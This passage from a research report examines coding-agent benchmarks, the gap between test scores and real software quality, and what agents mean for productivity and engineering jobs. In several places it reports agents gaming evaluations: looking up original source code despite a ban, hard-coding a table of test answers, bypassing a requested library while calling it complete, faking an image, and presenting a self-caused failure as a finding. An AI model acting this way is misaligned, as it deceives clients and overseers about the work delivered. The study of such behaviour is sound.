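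The doubt about whether models rely on memory is strongest for the most famous programs. By August, Claude Opus 5 had fully rebuilt nine of ProgramBench's 200 programs, more than four times the previous best, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026). The nine include the database SQLite and FFmpeg, the video software on which earlier models had done especially badly. If size were the main obstacle, Opus 5 should have finished most of the small programs before FFmpeg, but half of the 200 have fewer than about 8,600 lines and it finished only nine in total.

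Memory of well-known code is one possible explanation, and low test coverage may be another. ProgramBench's tests run only 46.7% of FFmpeg's lines, compared with about 80% for the average program. A rebuild could therefore pass every FFmpeg test and still lack features that the tests never use.

Epoch AI expects the ability that MirrorCode measures to carry over to programs a model has never seen, and the results of the screen make this plausible. A direct test would compare how agents perform on a company's internal program that has never been online and on an open-source program of similar size and purpose.

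### How agents can pass tests without building the program

The simplest shortcut in a reimplementation task is to write a program that passes every request to the original program. MirrorCode blocks this by scoring in a separate environment, and its held-out tests keep an agent from passing with stored answers. The scoring software also runs outside the agent's workspace and compares recorded outputs, so an agent can't change its own results.

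Epoch AI tested these defences by telling agents to cheat to get a high score. None succeeded against the current scaffold. This is better evidence that the defences work than reasoning from their design, though a more capable agent might find a weakness that these agents missed.

Neither benchmark normally allows internet access, and an experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why. They gave four models full access and told them cheating was forbidden. Nine language-model judges then read the record of each run, and the researchers counted a run as cheating if most of the judges did.

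By this count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. In most of these runs, the agent had looked up the original source code. The rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the programs for the three stronger models.

If an agent finds suitable code online, its time and cost are those of a search, and comparing them with the weeks an engineer needs to write the program makes no sense. A company might still be glad to have the code, provided the licence allowed its use.

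#### Visible and held-out tests

A program can do much better on the tests an agent sees than on other tests, even if the agent doesn't cheat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to the core of an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for instance, visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a held-out test requires all three in one query. The written specification also requires the combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets.

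The researchers subtracted the share of held-out tests passed from the share of visible tests passed. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the difference was often large. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Its grouping code couldn't recognise columns that came from joining two tables.

The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs had larger gaps than some large ones.

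Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. They found that deliberate exploits were rare, although the term suggests intent. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked alone but not together.

The most striking exploit came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever version did best on the visible tests.

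Adding visible tests doesn't always narrow the gap. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Longer runs didn't reliably close the gap either. They gave agents more time to repair a program, but also to fit it to the visible tests.

These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.6, and stronger models had smaller gaps. Still, the compiler from Carlini's project, which Zhao and colleagues also tested, shows that even a serious effort can miss what its tests leave out. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. About half of the held-out tests came from a collection its agents had already used during development. The compiler handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, including one that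 gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The tests that guided its development checked that valid programs ran properly, but not that the compiler rejected invalid ones.

MirrorCode's held-out tests give a different kind of evidence from SpecBench's. Epoch AI takes them from the same collection as the visible tests, so the two sets are probably similar. The held-out tests show whether a program works on more inputs of the same kinds, but they don't cover kinds that nobody thought to test.

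For gotree, this evidence is strong but limited. If the single failure was among the roughly 680 held-out tests, and those tests are a random sample of how people use gotree, then we can be 95% confident that the rebuilt program fails on less than about 0.7% of uses. Someone who runs 10,000 commands could still get about 70 wrong results. The true rate could be higher if people use gotree in ways the tests don't cover.

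Matching outputs may also prove less than a program's name suggests. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), agents rebuilt 13 kinds of industrial software, including a statistics package and a circuit simulator, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed on all 13. But the researchers warn that the scores for the fluid-dynamics program show only that it follows the required interface, not that it can solve the equations, which is why people would use it.

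A rebuild could also pass every ProgramBench test while running orders of magnitude slower than the original, as Yang and colleagues note.

### High scores with an unused library

An agent can also pass every test without delivering what the client asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table from React in Angular, using the original code as the specification. React and Angular are both frameworks for building web pages. The researchers wanted a reusable library of components that other developers could put into their own web pages.

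The researchers scored the work with 222 tests that operate a demonstration page in a browser. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made nine attempts, all in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. In three attempts, the agent had no access to the tests. In another three, it could run them but had instructions to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last three, it could run them without that instruction. Agents that could run the tests saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

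| | No tests | Tests with a warning | Tests without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, tests passed out of 222 | 165, 177, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| GPT-5.5, tests passed out of 222 | 148, 166, 173 | 161, 221, 222 | 221, 221, 222 |
| Opus 4.7, runs with part of the library unused or missing | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, runs with part of the library unused or missing | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

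In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access had nearly perfect scores.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demonstration page used the library for four features (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation). In seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the agent had written at least one feature directly into the page, and the library's version was either unused or missing. GPT-5.5 did this for 16 of 24 features and Opus 4.7 for 4 of 24. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

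To confirm that a page wasn't using the library's code, the researchers disabled the code and reran the tests. With the resizing code disabled, one GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29 resizing tests, while an Opus 4.7 version whose page did use the library failed 12.

The agents' own reports would not have revealed the problem. Several GPT-5.5 runs ended with a message describing the library as complete. A client who relied on that message and the test score would probably discover the problem only when another developer tried to use the library.

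Without the tests, the agents built real libraries but left out 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They wrote small tests of their own code but never tried the table in a browser as a user would. On average they passed 76% of the 222 tests, while agents that ran the tests passed almost 100%. This supports the view that visible tests explain much of the gap between MirrorCode and ProgramBench. The size of the effect doesn't apply directly to MirrorCode, because these agents could run every test that counted, while MirrorCode withholds about a third of its tests from agents.

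Ma and colleagues studied one task and two models, and they leave open how common the behaviour is. Their tests ran on a page separate from the library, so agents could put the code there instead. MirrorCode tests the delivered program, so an agent can't score with code that the client doesn't receive. The same risk arises whenever a client wants something the tests can't detect, such as reusable code.

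### Code that works but that no team would accept

METR compared automatic scoring with human review in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' developers. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project without further work.

Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers took on average to do the tasks themselves.

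These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far better and METR reviewed few attempts. But newer benchmarks still show a gap between code that works and code that an experienced engineer would approve.

*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for each model on a benchmark from the company Snorkel. The basic solve rate leaves out taste and design, which the "tasteful" solve rate includes.

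| Model, July 2026 | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the four on the basic measure and last on the stricter one. The choice of measure also changes the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A tasteful solution costs 3.6 times as much as a basic one for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 times as much for Fable 5.

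#### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They also listed the faults that would make them reject a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the others get a weighted score for correctness, tests, style and fit with the rest of the project.

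In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. On the previous version of the benchmark, the three models scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6%, respectively.

Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is the minimum share of its solutions that had no faults that would block a merge, since no solution can score above 100%. The true share is probably higher, because few solutions are likely to be perfect on every other point.

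The standard may also be stricter than the one human contributors meet. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and its reviewers often found cases the accepted change had missed. Some of those human changes might also fail Cognition's standard. To compare agents with professionals, Cognition would need to have experienced engineers attempt the same tasks under the same rules. Cognition sells coding agents, so it also has a commercial interest in which model weaknesses buyers consider important.

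#### Every's rewrite benchmark

The *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) from Every, a media and software company, includes human scores. It uses the code of Proof, a document editor that several people can use at once. Proof kept crashing after its launch because several parts of the program could each change what counted as the current document. Agents have to redesign the system around a single authoritative version of the document and remove the old code.

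Most of the 100 points are for a clear design, a simpler program, the removal of old code and proof that earlier failures won't return. Passing tests count as supporting evidence but don't determine the score. Senior engineers' rewrites of the same code scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63, GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5.

Opus 4.7, which rebuilt gotree with one failed test, got 12.5 of 20 points for its plan on Proof, but only 2 of 25 for making the program simpler and 2 of 17 for removing the old code. It could apparently describe a better design without carrying it out.

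Fable 5's score of 91 is the best evidence here that an agent can match senior engineers at restructuring code, but it comes from a single run. The models received different follow-up instructions from Every, and GPT-5.5 worked from a plan that Opus 4.7 had written. Two graders gave Opus 4.7's work 29 and 38 points, so differences of a few points mean little. The engineers' versions also helped set the scoring scale, which probably favours solutions like theirs.

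### Whether code structure matters if agents maintain it

Agents organise programs differently from people when they aren't told how. Yang and colleagues compared ProgramBench rebuilds that passed at least 75% of their tests with the original programs. The median rebuild had three files, while the median original had 15. Agents also wrote far fewer functions (named blocks of code). Opus 4.7's rebuilds had a median of 39 functions, compared with 133 in the originals, and its functions were slightly longer on average.

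Missing features explain some of this difference, and a small program can work well as a single file. A larger single-file program makes it harder for people to find the code they need, change one part without affecting others and divide the work.

A company that leaves all maintenance to agents may not need code that suits people, since an agent can read a long file in seconds. METR raised this possibility in 2025 but thought it somewhat unlikely, because good documentation, tests and structure seem useful to anyone working on a large project.

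The evidence since then mostly supports METR. In Carlini's project, agents maintained their own compiler and kept breaking old features when they added new ones. The SpecBench database failed because its features had no common way of keeping track of columns. This structural fault produced wrong answers whether or not anyone read the code. In its opening instruction to the agents, Every described Proof's failing code as "vibecoded", meaning written by AI with little human review.

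The reply is stronger if agents can also repair bad structure, as Fable 5 did with Proof. Rebuilding may become cheaper than careful maintenance. If a company could replace a program for a few hundred dollars, it might let the code deteriorate and then order a new version, as long as the old program still worked well enough to serve as the reference.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving agents the same program in two versions, one well organised and one in a single file, asking for the same 50 changes to each, and comparing the failures and the cost.

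### How ordinary work differs from reimplementation

Clients often can't define what software should do as exactly as a reference program does, because they haven't thought about every case or have left out something they consider obvious. Cognition finds that models now follow long, careful specifications very well but still struggle to infer what a user wants from an informal request. In one of its examples, a user reports a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. A good engineer would look for the second bug and fix both.

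These tests also treat whatever the reference program does as correct. Ma and colleagues expected agents to reproduce any bugs in the React table, and MirrorCode requires agents to do the same for an exact match. In ordinary work, the task is often to fix a bug, so someone has to decide what the program should do instead.

Agents write a reimplementation from scratch, but most engineers add to existing code. The two projects in METR's comparison had about 100,000 and 8 million lines, and changes had to follow each project's conventions and reuse its existing code. An agent that quickly writes a new function for such a project may have made a mistake if the project already had one that does the same job.

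Existing software usually has users. People had created more than 4,000 documents in Proof before the rewrite, and a new version that lost them would have failed however clean its code was. The rebuilt gotree had no users whose work it could damage.

Feedback is slower too. An agent gets test results on demand in MirrorCode, but Proof's faults caused trouble only after launch, when people began to rely on it. Suppose an engineer takes two weeks to write a feature, and its main faults take another eight weeks of use to appear. If an agent writes the same feature in a day, the total falls from ten weeks to a little over eight, so the whole job is only about 1.2 times as fast.

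## From one task to productivity and jobs

If an agent does one task at one-thirtieth of the cost, the team using it does not become 30 times more productive, because engineers also decide what to build, talk to users, review one another's changes and deal with failures. The agent doesn't reduce the time they spend on this other work unless it can do some of that too.

### The limit set by unautomated work

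Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and agents take on 16 hours (40%) of that work at negligible cost. The work that used to fill the week now takes the engineer 24 hours, so the engineer can produce at most 1.67 times as much (40/24).

More generally, if agents take over a share *s* of the work at 1/*r* of its former cost, output per dollar rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*r*)

as long as each unit of output still needs the same mix of work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one faster part speeds up a whole machine. If *s* is 40% and *r* is 30, the factor is 1.63. Making the agents free would raise it only to 1.67, while extending them to 60% of the work at the same price would raise it to 2.38. Once agents are cheap, the range of work they can take over matters far more than their price. To multiply output by 30, even free agents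 would have to take over 96.7% of the work.

The time people spend instructing agents and checking their work lowers the limit further. In the right-hand column below, that time equals a quarter of the hours the agents took over.

| Share of hours agents take over | Output if agents need no attention | Output if they need a quarter of those hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.18 times |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 1.43 times |
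| 60% | 2.5 times | 1.82 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.5 times |

Factors other than the engineers' hours can also limit output. If a team used to submit 10 changes a week and the company's security group can approve at most 12, output can rise by only 20%, no matter how many changes the agents write.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, make the same argument about research. They analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, but doing these tasks faster may not speed up discovery much if experiments take as long as before. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests.

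### How cheap agents change what people work on

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of whatever has become cheap. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift that differ for this reason:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI.
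- Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, after they have changed what they do.

In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

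The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so an engineer needs some of both. Under that assumption, value rises by 41%.

The three measures differ more as AI gets faster. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The 67% matches the 1.67 from Amdahl's law, because half of the engineer's day goes to work that becomes five times as fast. So the law limits the gain only for people who keep the same mix of work, and those who can usefully change the mix may gain more.

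Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the mathematics behind METR's post. Suppose AI cuts the time for one kind of task from *t*₀ to *t*₁ hours, and the number a person does rises from *x*₀ to *x*₁. Measured in hours of the person's time, the gain in value then lies between two limits:

(*t*₀ − *t*₁)*x*₀ ≤ gain in value ≤ (*t*₀ − *t*₁)*x*₁

The lower limit is the time saved on tasks the person was already doing. The upper limit also counts each additional task as worth *t*₀ hours. This overstates the value of the additional tasks, because the person could have spent *t*₀ hours on each of them earlier and chose not to.

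Suppose an engineer wants a small tool that would take 40 hours to write and would save about three hours of work. Without AI, the engineer never writes it. With an agent, writing it takes one hour. This looks like a saving of 39 hours, but the engineer is only two hours better off. METR calls this a "Cadillac task". Cunningham and Whitfill show that for such tasks the upper limit can exceed the true gain by any factor. One of them began to build personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. He doesn't consider this a large rise in productivity, because the apps had not been worth writing before.

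The gotree rebuild is an extreme case because anyone can download gotree for free. No company would have paid an engineer to spend 2 to 17 weeks rewriting it, so the agent didn't save anyone that time. An estimate like this would measure a saving only for a program that a company was about to pay someone to write.

For the same reason, the hours that Epoch AI estimated for the Codex contributors are an upper bound on the time saved. METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, also presents Amy Deng's estimates from Claude Code sessions as an upper bound on productivity gains.

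Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In METR's square-root example, eight times as many pull requests and the same number of documents would give 2.8 times the value. If coding contributed a third of the value instead of half, the value would exactly double.

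Estimates for the whole economy have a similar weakness. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who calculated that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They found regular use of Claude in 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut task time by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. A standard approximation multiplies the share of work by the natural logarithm of the speed-up, and 0.11 × ln 5 is about 0.18. METR thinks the result is probably too high because the fivefold speed-up comes from the requests people chose to give Claude. A translator may save 80% of the time on the paragraphs they give Claude and much less on the rest of the job.

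METR's ordering of the three measures assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task. If they are wrong, they may spend more time on work that AI slows down, and the order can reverse.

### Trials with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial suggests people can be wrong about this. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points (METR, 2026).

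The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference, but METR thinks developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026.

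The true effect may be much larger than either figure, because many developers refused to join or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR that they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. For example, if a developer has nine tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.8 hours with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it, AI saves 30% of the time across all ten. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured time saving is 4%.

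Unfinished tasks also distort the result. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks that barred it. METR therefore calls its data very weak evidence of the size of any improvement since early 2025.

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone AI, and participants using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match eight hours of work done with Claude Opus 4.6. But making a script run faster is the kind of task agents do well, because a computer can measure every improvement. If a researcher spends 40% of the week on such work and a model makes that work 1.8 times as fast, the researcher's output rises by about 22%, assuming the rest of the work takes as long as before.

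#### Robot programmers at a small company

A trial at AKE Technologies, a small German company that programs industrial robots for factories, shows how poorly agents can do in a specialised job. The company's engineers write in RAPID, a language that one robot manufacturer uses, and check the robot's movements in a visual simulator. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, had four of the engineers do six kinds of ordinary task on two days, eight weeks apart. Each was meant to do every kind of task with an agent on one day and without AI on the other, but one missed the second day.

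On the first day, the engineers finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 9 of 12 without it. On the second, they finished 1 of 9 with the agent and 5 of 9 without it. The head of the team also rated from 1 to 5 how well the solutions worked. Those made with the agent averaged 1.7 on the first day and 1.8 on the second, and those made without it averaged 2.3 on both days.

The engineers lost much of the time by delegating everything to the agent, even adding or removing a comma. For each small change, the agent rewrote large parts of the program, and as the conversations grew longer, it drifted away from nearly correct solutions. Fares and Herbold observed that its first answers were often a good starting point. The agent helped most with the highly repetitive task of writing movements between many pairs of positions. On the second day, the engineer with the most AI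 experience finished that task in 15 minutes with the agent, compared with 18 minutes without AI on the first day.

These results are weak evidence of what the best agents can do. The company's customers don't allow their data to leave the building, so the engineers used Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on a server with a single graphics chip. The agent also couldn't see the simulator. The trial had only four engineers, and the head of the team knew which solutions came from the agent. But many small companies have the same data restrictions and budget, so the price and ability of Fable 5.2 are irrelevant to them.

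### What technical workers report

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and give much more favourable results. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. The theory of task substitution predicts that speed will increase more than value.

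The respondents may still be overestimating both. The median respondent, looking back at March 2025, put the gain in value at 1.3 times, although METR's trial from the same period found that AI made developers slower. The two groups did different work, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. METR also examined the seven people who reported gains of at least ten times on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

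The sample may also be skewed, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who find AI useful may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer.

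The evidence for early 2026 therefore ranges from a saving of a few per cent of task time in METR's second trial to a doubling of value in its survey. The trial probably understates the effect, and the survey probably overstates it. Both figures are far below gotree's cost ratio, which ranges from 32 to 271.

### Tests based on paid work

Two benchmarks try to get closer to the labour market by using work of a kind that people have done for pay.

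The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web applications. According to the benchmark's 2025 paper, the projects took freelancers an average of about 29 hours and cost an average of about $630, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

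The best agent had a rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Part of the rise comes from better scaffolds, according to Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a repost of the announcement.

A client who tried Fable 5 first and hired a freelancer whenever it failed would still pay the freelancer for 84% of projects. Even if the agent and the review were free, the client would save only 16% if the projects that Fable 5 completes are of average price, and less if they are cheaper than average. To break even on a $630 project, the client could spend at most about $100 on the agent's attempt and the review together. On a $200 project, the limit is $32, which would pay for less than 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

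Review is hard to automate here. The benchmark's makers built an AI judge that opened the agent's work and the professional's, then decided whether a client would accept the agent's. They adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of four earlier agents, which was 3.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge greatly overestimated the rate for two newer models. Work can also look better than it is. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building when the client needed a 3D model.

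OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, launched in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Others in the same occupation compare the model's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on just under 48% of tasks. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

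The GDPval paper is unusual in including the time and cost of reviewing a model's answers. A professional took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's answer, at a cost of $86. Using GPT-5 alone cut the time by a factor of 90 and the cost by a factor of 474, but its answers met the professional standard on only about 39% of tasks. If a professional reviewed each answer and redid the tasks the model had failed, the time fell by a factor of only 1.12 and the cost by a factor of only 1.18.

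With the same review time, a success rate of 71% would make the work about 1.8 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make it only about 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each answer. To speed the work up much more, a company would have to trust the model enough to check less.

The 71% result on GDPval and the 2.5% result on the Remote Labor Index came within three months of each other. GDPval tasks take about seven hours, compared with 29 for the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and most require a document, spreadsheet or presentation based on files the model receives. Many of the freelance projects require several kinds of files that fit together, or the kind of visual work models did worst on. Both benchmarks compare agents with paid professionals, but they could give an employer very different ideas of how much work agents can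 do.

Epoch AI's tests of its own work help explain why high scores have had a limited effect. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models by the standards Epoch AI applies to employees, and the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That doesn't mean they saved 65% of the work, because someone had to find and fix the faults in each result, and some were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs gave no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

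An organisation can stop doing a task itself once the agent's work is reliably good enough to use. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable simple chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. A small improvement in a model can therefore save much more labour than a large one, if the small one makes the model's work reliably good enough on many tasks and the large one does not. The newer models that Hong tested are not reliably good enough on the remaining tasks.

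### Cheaper software and the demand for engineers

If agents let an engineer produce 1.67 times as much, a company can build the same software with 40% fewer engineers or keep them all and build more. Which happens across the industry depends on how much more software people buy when its price falls.

Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the labour needed to produce software falls to 60% of its former level, and the price falls in proportion. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, purchases rise by a factor of 1.67^*e*. Each purchase needs 60% as much labour as before, so employment changes by a factor of 1.67^(*e* − 1).

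| Elasticity of demand | Software sold | Engineers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 times as much | 23% fewer |
| 1 | 1.67 times as much | No change |
| 2 | 2.78 times as much | 67% more |

The optimistic case is that the elasticity is above 1. Companies have long lists of features and repairs they never get round to, and many small firms can't afford custom software. Cadillac tasks are evidence that cheap agents create new demand.

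They are also the weak point in the argument. When a researcher has an agent build a personal app, the amount of software grows but nobody hires an engineer. The calculation above assumes that each new program still needs 60% of the old amount of human work. If agents can write many of the new programs without an engineer, demand for software can rise quickly while demand for engineers falls. The case for replacement also requires only that agents take over work faster than new work for people appears, even if they can't do everything an engineer does.

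#### What companies spend on agents

Companies are buying coding agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion, and reported that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising sharply. At the $208,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer, the combined $105 billion would pay for about half a million engineers. The two companies' customers spend less than $105 billion on coding agents, because that revenue also includes chatbot subscriptions and all other uses.

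Spending on agents doesn't by itself show whether they replace engineers. A company that uses agents to avoid hiring may spend as much on them as one that gives them to a growing team, but their payrolls would differ. In Herbold's simulation, the cheapest teams usually spent more on developers than on agents, which suggests that a company can use agents heavily and still have a large payroll.

#### How many agents could run

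*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that there could soon be enough AI chips to run roughly 30 to 170 million agents at once using the most capable models. Li and Bye used forecasts of memory-chip shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Because agents can run for all 168 hours of the week, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run.

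These figures assume that all the chips run agents continuously. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the agents would work as many hours as 28 to 140 million employees.

An hour of an agent's time also isn't equal to an hour of a person's, because the agent may finish a person's week of work in that hour or make no progress. People also have to give the agents something useful to do. If every four hours of agent work needed one hour of human attention, the full number of agents would keep 35 to 175 million people busy full time.

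Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough demand. At current prices, even the 20% share would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while AI companies' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold each year. One reader objects that prices have been falling by about half every quarter, so the same work would bring in far less. Lower prices make the agents easier for companies to afford, but those companies would still need enough suitable work for the agents.

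#### Employment so far

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the gap comes from people companies never hired rather than from layoffs. This is what one would expect if companies used agents to do more work with their existing staff. The report suggests AI as a possible cause but doesn't show that it is the cause.

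One reason to doubt this is that the decline began in 2023, when agents could do very little by themselves. As late as October 2025, the best one completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Interest rates had risen sharply and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, so hiring would probably have slowed anyway. The 1.5 million figure is also more than twice the actual fall in jobs, and much of it depends on assuming that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate. AI could still account for a larger part of the gap in 2026 than in 2023, since agents have improved so much.

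More recently, however, the share of American jobs that were vacant rose from a low of 4% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026. Finance and professional services, two fields that seem vulnerable to AI, led the increase. But Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, also reports that hiring and layoff rates held steady. Employers may be advertising jobs they are slow to fill, and one month's vacancies can't outweigh a three-year trend.

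Forecasts are also inconclusive. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) say that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that 6 to 16 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. They expect much of the job growth to be in healthcare, construction and management, so total employment could rise even if the number of software engineers falls.

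None of these figures separates engineers from other white-collar workers, or companies that use agents heavily from those that don't. Researchers could learn more by following similar software companies that adopted agents at different times and comparing how many engineers each company hired, how experienced those engineers were, and how much software the company delivered.

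## From task lengths to capability forecasts

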